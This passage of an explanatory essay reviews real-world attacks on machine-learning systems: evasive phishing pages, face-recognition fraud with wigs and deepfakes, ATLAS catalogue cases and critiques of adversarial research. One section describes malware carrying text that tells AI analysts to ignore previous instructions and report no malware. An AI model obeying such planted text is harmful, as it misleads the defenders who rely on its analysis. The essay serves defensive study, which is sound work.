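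Participants recognized 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the criminals' evasive ones, so the ordinary pages fooled them 49% of the time and the evasive pages 37%. By these figures, a phisher who switches to evasive pages has to show people about a third more pages to deceive the same number. That is a small disadvantage if the detector would otherwise block most of the pages. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more careful than people usually are.

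The researchers' own alterations show that a phishing page can evade a detector without becoming easier for people to recognize. When they added small images at the bottom of the page, changed the background or made the password visible, people recognized between 50% and 56% of the pages as phishing, about the same as for ordinary phishing pages. Only typing errors made the pages easier to recognize, raising the share to 85%. However, the researchers' pages had evaded a different kind of detector from the commercial one, so the same alterations might not have worked against it.

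Draganovic and colleagues ran a similar study with 126 people and didn't tell them it was about phishing. Most of the evasive pages that Sigma supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognized some of them. But a few well-made pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts. The researchers suggest that companies with limited time should first fix the detector's errors on pages that also deceive people.

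Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition called MLSEC, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the four leading teams to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. A criminal might well prefer the faster approach, unless the extra queries were likely to attract attention.

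Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. They quote a comment on the economics of cybercrime that finding an adversarial example is cheap compared with building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark on them.

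### Fraud against face recognition

The largest recorded number of real attempts was against face recognition. ID.me, a company that verifies people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, or over 400 a day. Vassilev and colleagues report that, to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic, people wore masks, used deepfakes (artificially generated images or videos of a person) or showed the camera pictures and videos of someone else. The figure covers only the attempts that the company detected, not any others that succeeded.

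US federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had verified fake driver's licences through ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes what may be the same case. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, a man used stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs to obtain fake licences. He made at least 180 claims, dozens of which the authorities approved, and received at least $3.4 million.

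Vassilev and colleagues list the wig case as evasion, but the model may have made no mistake. According to the ATLAS record, the system matched a selfie to the photograph on the licence. The match was correct, since both showed the same man. The licence was false, but a face-matching model can't detect that by comparing faces. The wigs presumably made it harder to notice that one man was applying under many names.

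PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* describes another similar criminal case. The attackers fed a generated video of their victim to a face recognition service that expected live pictures from a camera. They gained access to a tax system in the victim's name and used it to send fraudulent invoices. If the face in the video resembled the victim's, the model identified it correctly. The system wrongly treated the video as live pictures of a person in front of the camera.

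Adversarial training would therefore have done little to prevent either fraud. Researchers have fooled face recognition with computed patterns on eyeglass frames, but these criminals did not need them. They attacked the parts of the system around the model, such as the licence and the camera feed.

### Demonstrations and crimes in the same catalogue

ATLAS includes both crimes and attacks by researchers, so the number of cases in it is weak evidence of what criminals do. In December 2025, for example, MITRE added a case in which attackers used face-swapping software to pass the identity checks that banks and similar firms make on new customers. Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that the attackers were employees of iProov, which sells face verification, and that they worked in a test environment. The case is evidence that the method can work,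 but not that anybody has used it to commit fraud. iProov also has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger.

The ATLAS cases on malware and email that Vassilev and colleagues discuss are all demonstrations as well:

- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, evaded a deep learning detector that looks for messages between malware and the people controlling it.
- The company also evaded a detector of the web addresses that some malware generates automatically to contact its operators.
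- Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a surrogate model and using what they learned from it against the real system.
- Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus product with strings from a video game.

Vassilev and colleagues say that none of these demonstrations led to attacks in the wild. The work still matters to defenders because it involved commercial products. Of the cases described here, though, only the frauds show which attacks are already happening.

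### Malware with a message for AI analysts

Security companies have begun to use large language models to read suspicious code and explain what it does, which gives malware authors a new reason to put text in their programs. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, 2025) describes a malware sample named Skynet, which somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, in early June 2025. The sample contained plain-English text telling any AI model reading the code to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware.

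The passage didn't work when Check Point, a security company, gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both carried on with their original task. The program seemed unfinished. It displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, and its author may only have been experimenting. According to PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, ATLAS classifies the case as an incident by an unknown attacker, but there is no report that the sample harmed anybody.

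In the NIST taxonomy this is prompt injection, which is separate from evasion, although the apparent aim was the same as in the Cylance attack. Both attacks also add text that has no effect on what the program does. Skylight's researchers had to discover which strings would raise the score, whereas Skynet's author seems to have guessed what instructions a language model might follow.

Skynet also used several older tricks to avoid analysis, such as checking whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which analysts can safely observe malware. Check Point expects more attempts to mislead AI tools, because attackers responded to such test environments with hundreds of techniques for evading them. The failure of one clumsy attempt against two models from 2025 is weak evidence about how well later attempts will work.

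### Is research studying the wrong attacks?

The recorded crimes look very different from the attacks in most research papers. Phishers cropped logos and fraudsters wore wigs, while image researchers limited themselves to changing each pixel by a few brightness steps. This difference leads to two criticisms of the field, one about the rules researchers impose on the attacker and one about the access they grant.

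*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questioned the limit on the size of changes in 2018, since real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. The paper proposes that research claiming to be about security should, at a minimum, give one convincing example of a real system and an attacker who would have to follow the rules being studied. Researchers may consider future threats, but should favour situations that already occur.

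The phishing pages meet this standard easily. The attacker may change anything as long as people still believe the page, and Yuan and colleagues could measure whether they did. An L-infinity limit of 8 brightness steps is much harder to justify. A phisher who replaces a white background with a black one changes each background pixel by 255 steps, but the size of the change doesn't matter if customers still type in their passwords.

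*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 paper from IBM Research, argues that researchers assume attackers have too much access and power. For example, they assume an attacker can bypass any defence that isn't part of the model itself. A new defence then has to be almost perfect and built into the model to count as a success. The paper blames these assumptions for the lack of progress on defences.

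Facebook's spam detection, one of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows what such tests leave out. It has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block attacks that involve many attempts, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages or other events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which of their actions triggered a response, or even that a model was involved. An algorithm like HopSkipJump, which needs a prompt output for each of thousands of nearly identical inputs, could do very well against the last model in a laboratory but never get the outputs it needs from the full system.

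Similar objections apply to systems that look for intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't normally see the gradients of such a system or send it test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. It also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this and doesn't report a new search.

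How much access an attacker can realistically get depends largely on where the model runs. Facebook can hide its spam filter behind other layers. Cylance's model ran on customers' computers, so the supposedly excessive assumption about attackers' access was accurate for that product. A company that runs its model on its own servers has a better case for testing the whole system, including query limits and human review. It should still test transfer attacks, because they can work with a single submission.

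### What worst-case tests are for

Defenders of the usual research can reply that attacks with full access are meant to show how wrong a model can be within a given set of changes, not to predict what the average criminal will do. A model that withstands such an attack will probably also withstand weaker attackers searching the same set. If the attack succeeds, it reveals errors that attackers without full access could also exploit if they found another way to reach them.

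Attackers may be able to find those errors without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of an input to change, then tries several candidates and keeps the best one. According to the paper, a real attacker might instead use fuzzing, trying many random changes to see which ones work. Gradients save effort by identifying the most important places to change, but an attacker with enough time may not need them.

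The worst-case argument holds only for attackers who search the same set of inputs as the test. A test with small pixel changes measures the worst case among those changes, which don't include cropping a logo. The argument is therefore a much better reason to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model than to assume that the attacker makes only tiny changes.

### What the records leave out

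Recorded cases probably also undercount evasion, because successful attacks tend to go unnoticed. This problem is severe in the phishing study, whose 100 pages came from samples that the detector marked as uncertain. In a system like Sigma's, a page that lowers the detector's confidence a little goes to an analyst, while one that lowers it a lot passes as harmless and is never reviewed. The study therefore examined only attacks that had partly worked, and its data would not include a phisher who had computed a more effective alteration.

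A company could look for such pages by having analysts check a random sample of the pages the detector passed. If one in 10,000 were phishing, the analysts would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. This is expensive, but the company could reduce the work by checking pages that customers later reported.

Finding a missed page still wouldn't reveal how its author made it. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving that attackers use gradients a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to give. They conclude that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for research into the traces that computed examples leave. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in their title.

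Any lack of evidence would fit the argument that attacks are undercounted, so it is a reason to distrust low counts but not to believe in a particular number of hidden attacks. The economic evidence is more informative. As long as cropping a logo works, a phisher gains little from learning to compute a perturbation. That could change if detectors became good at recognizing cropped logos, or if somebody sold a tool that computed perturbations automatically.

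### Simple changes that nobody tested

The phishing tricks confused a detector that a security company was using to protect customers, though they seem obvious once listed. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, most of this detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already warned that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

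People can overlook a change that is easy to see. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, participants explained what had influenced their judgement of each page. Only three of the 89 analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. Many participants correctly called these pages phishing but gave unrelated reasons. People reviewing a detector's mistakes could likewise overlook the change that caused them, even one as large as a new background.

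Standard robustness tests don't fill this gap. A developer who runs PGD on screenshots with a limit of 8 brightness steps can get an excellent result without testing a stretched logo. Even a developer who knows that phishers stretch logos also has to know that stretching affects this particular model, how much stretching it takes, and which other changes make the effect worse. The eleven changes in the table alone form 55 pairs, although a few are impossible, such as a logo that is both missing and blurry.

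A program can test all of these combinations at different strengths on every brand in a company's collection, which probably requires less skill than designing an adaptive attack. But it can only test changes that somebody has put on the list. The list in the phishing study came from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so it would not include a trick that made the detector accept a page with high confidence.
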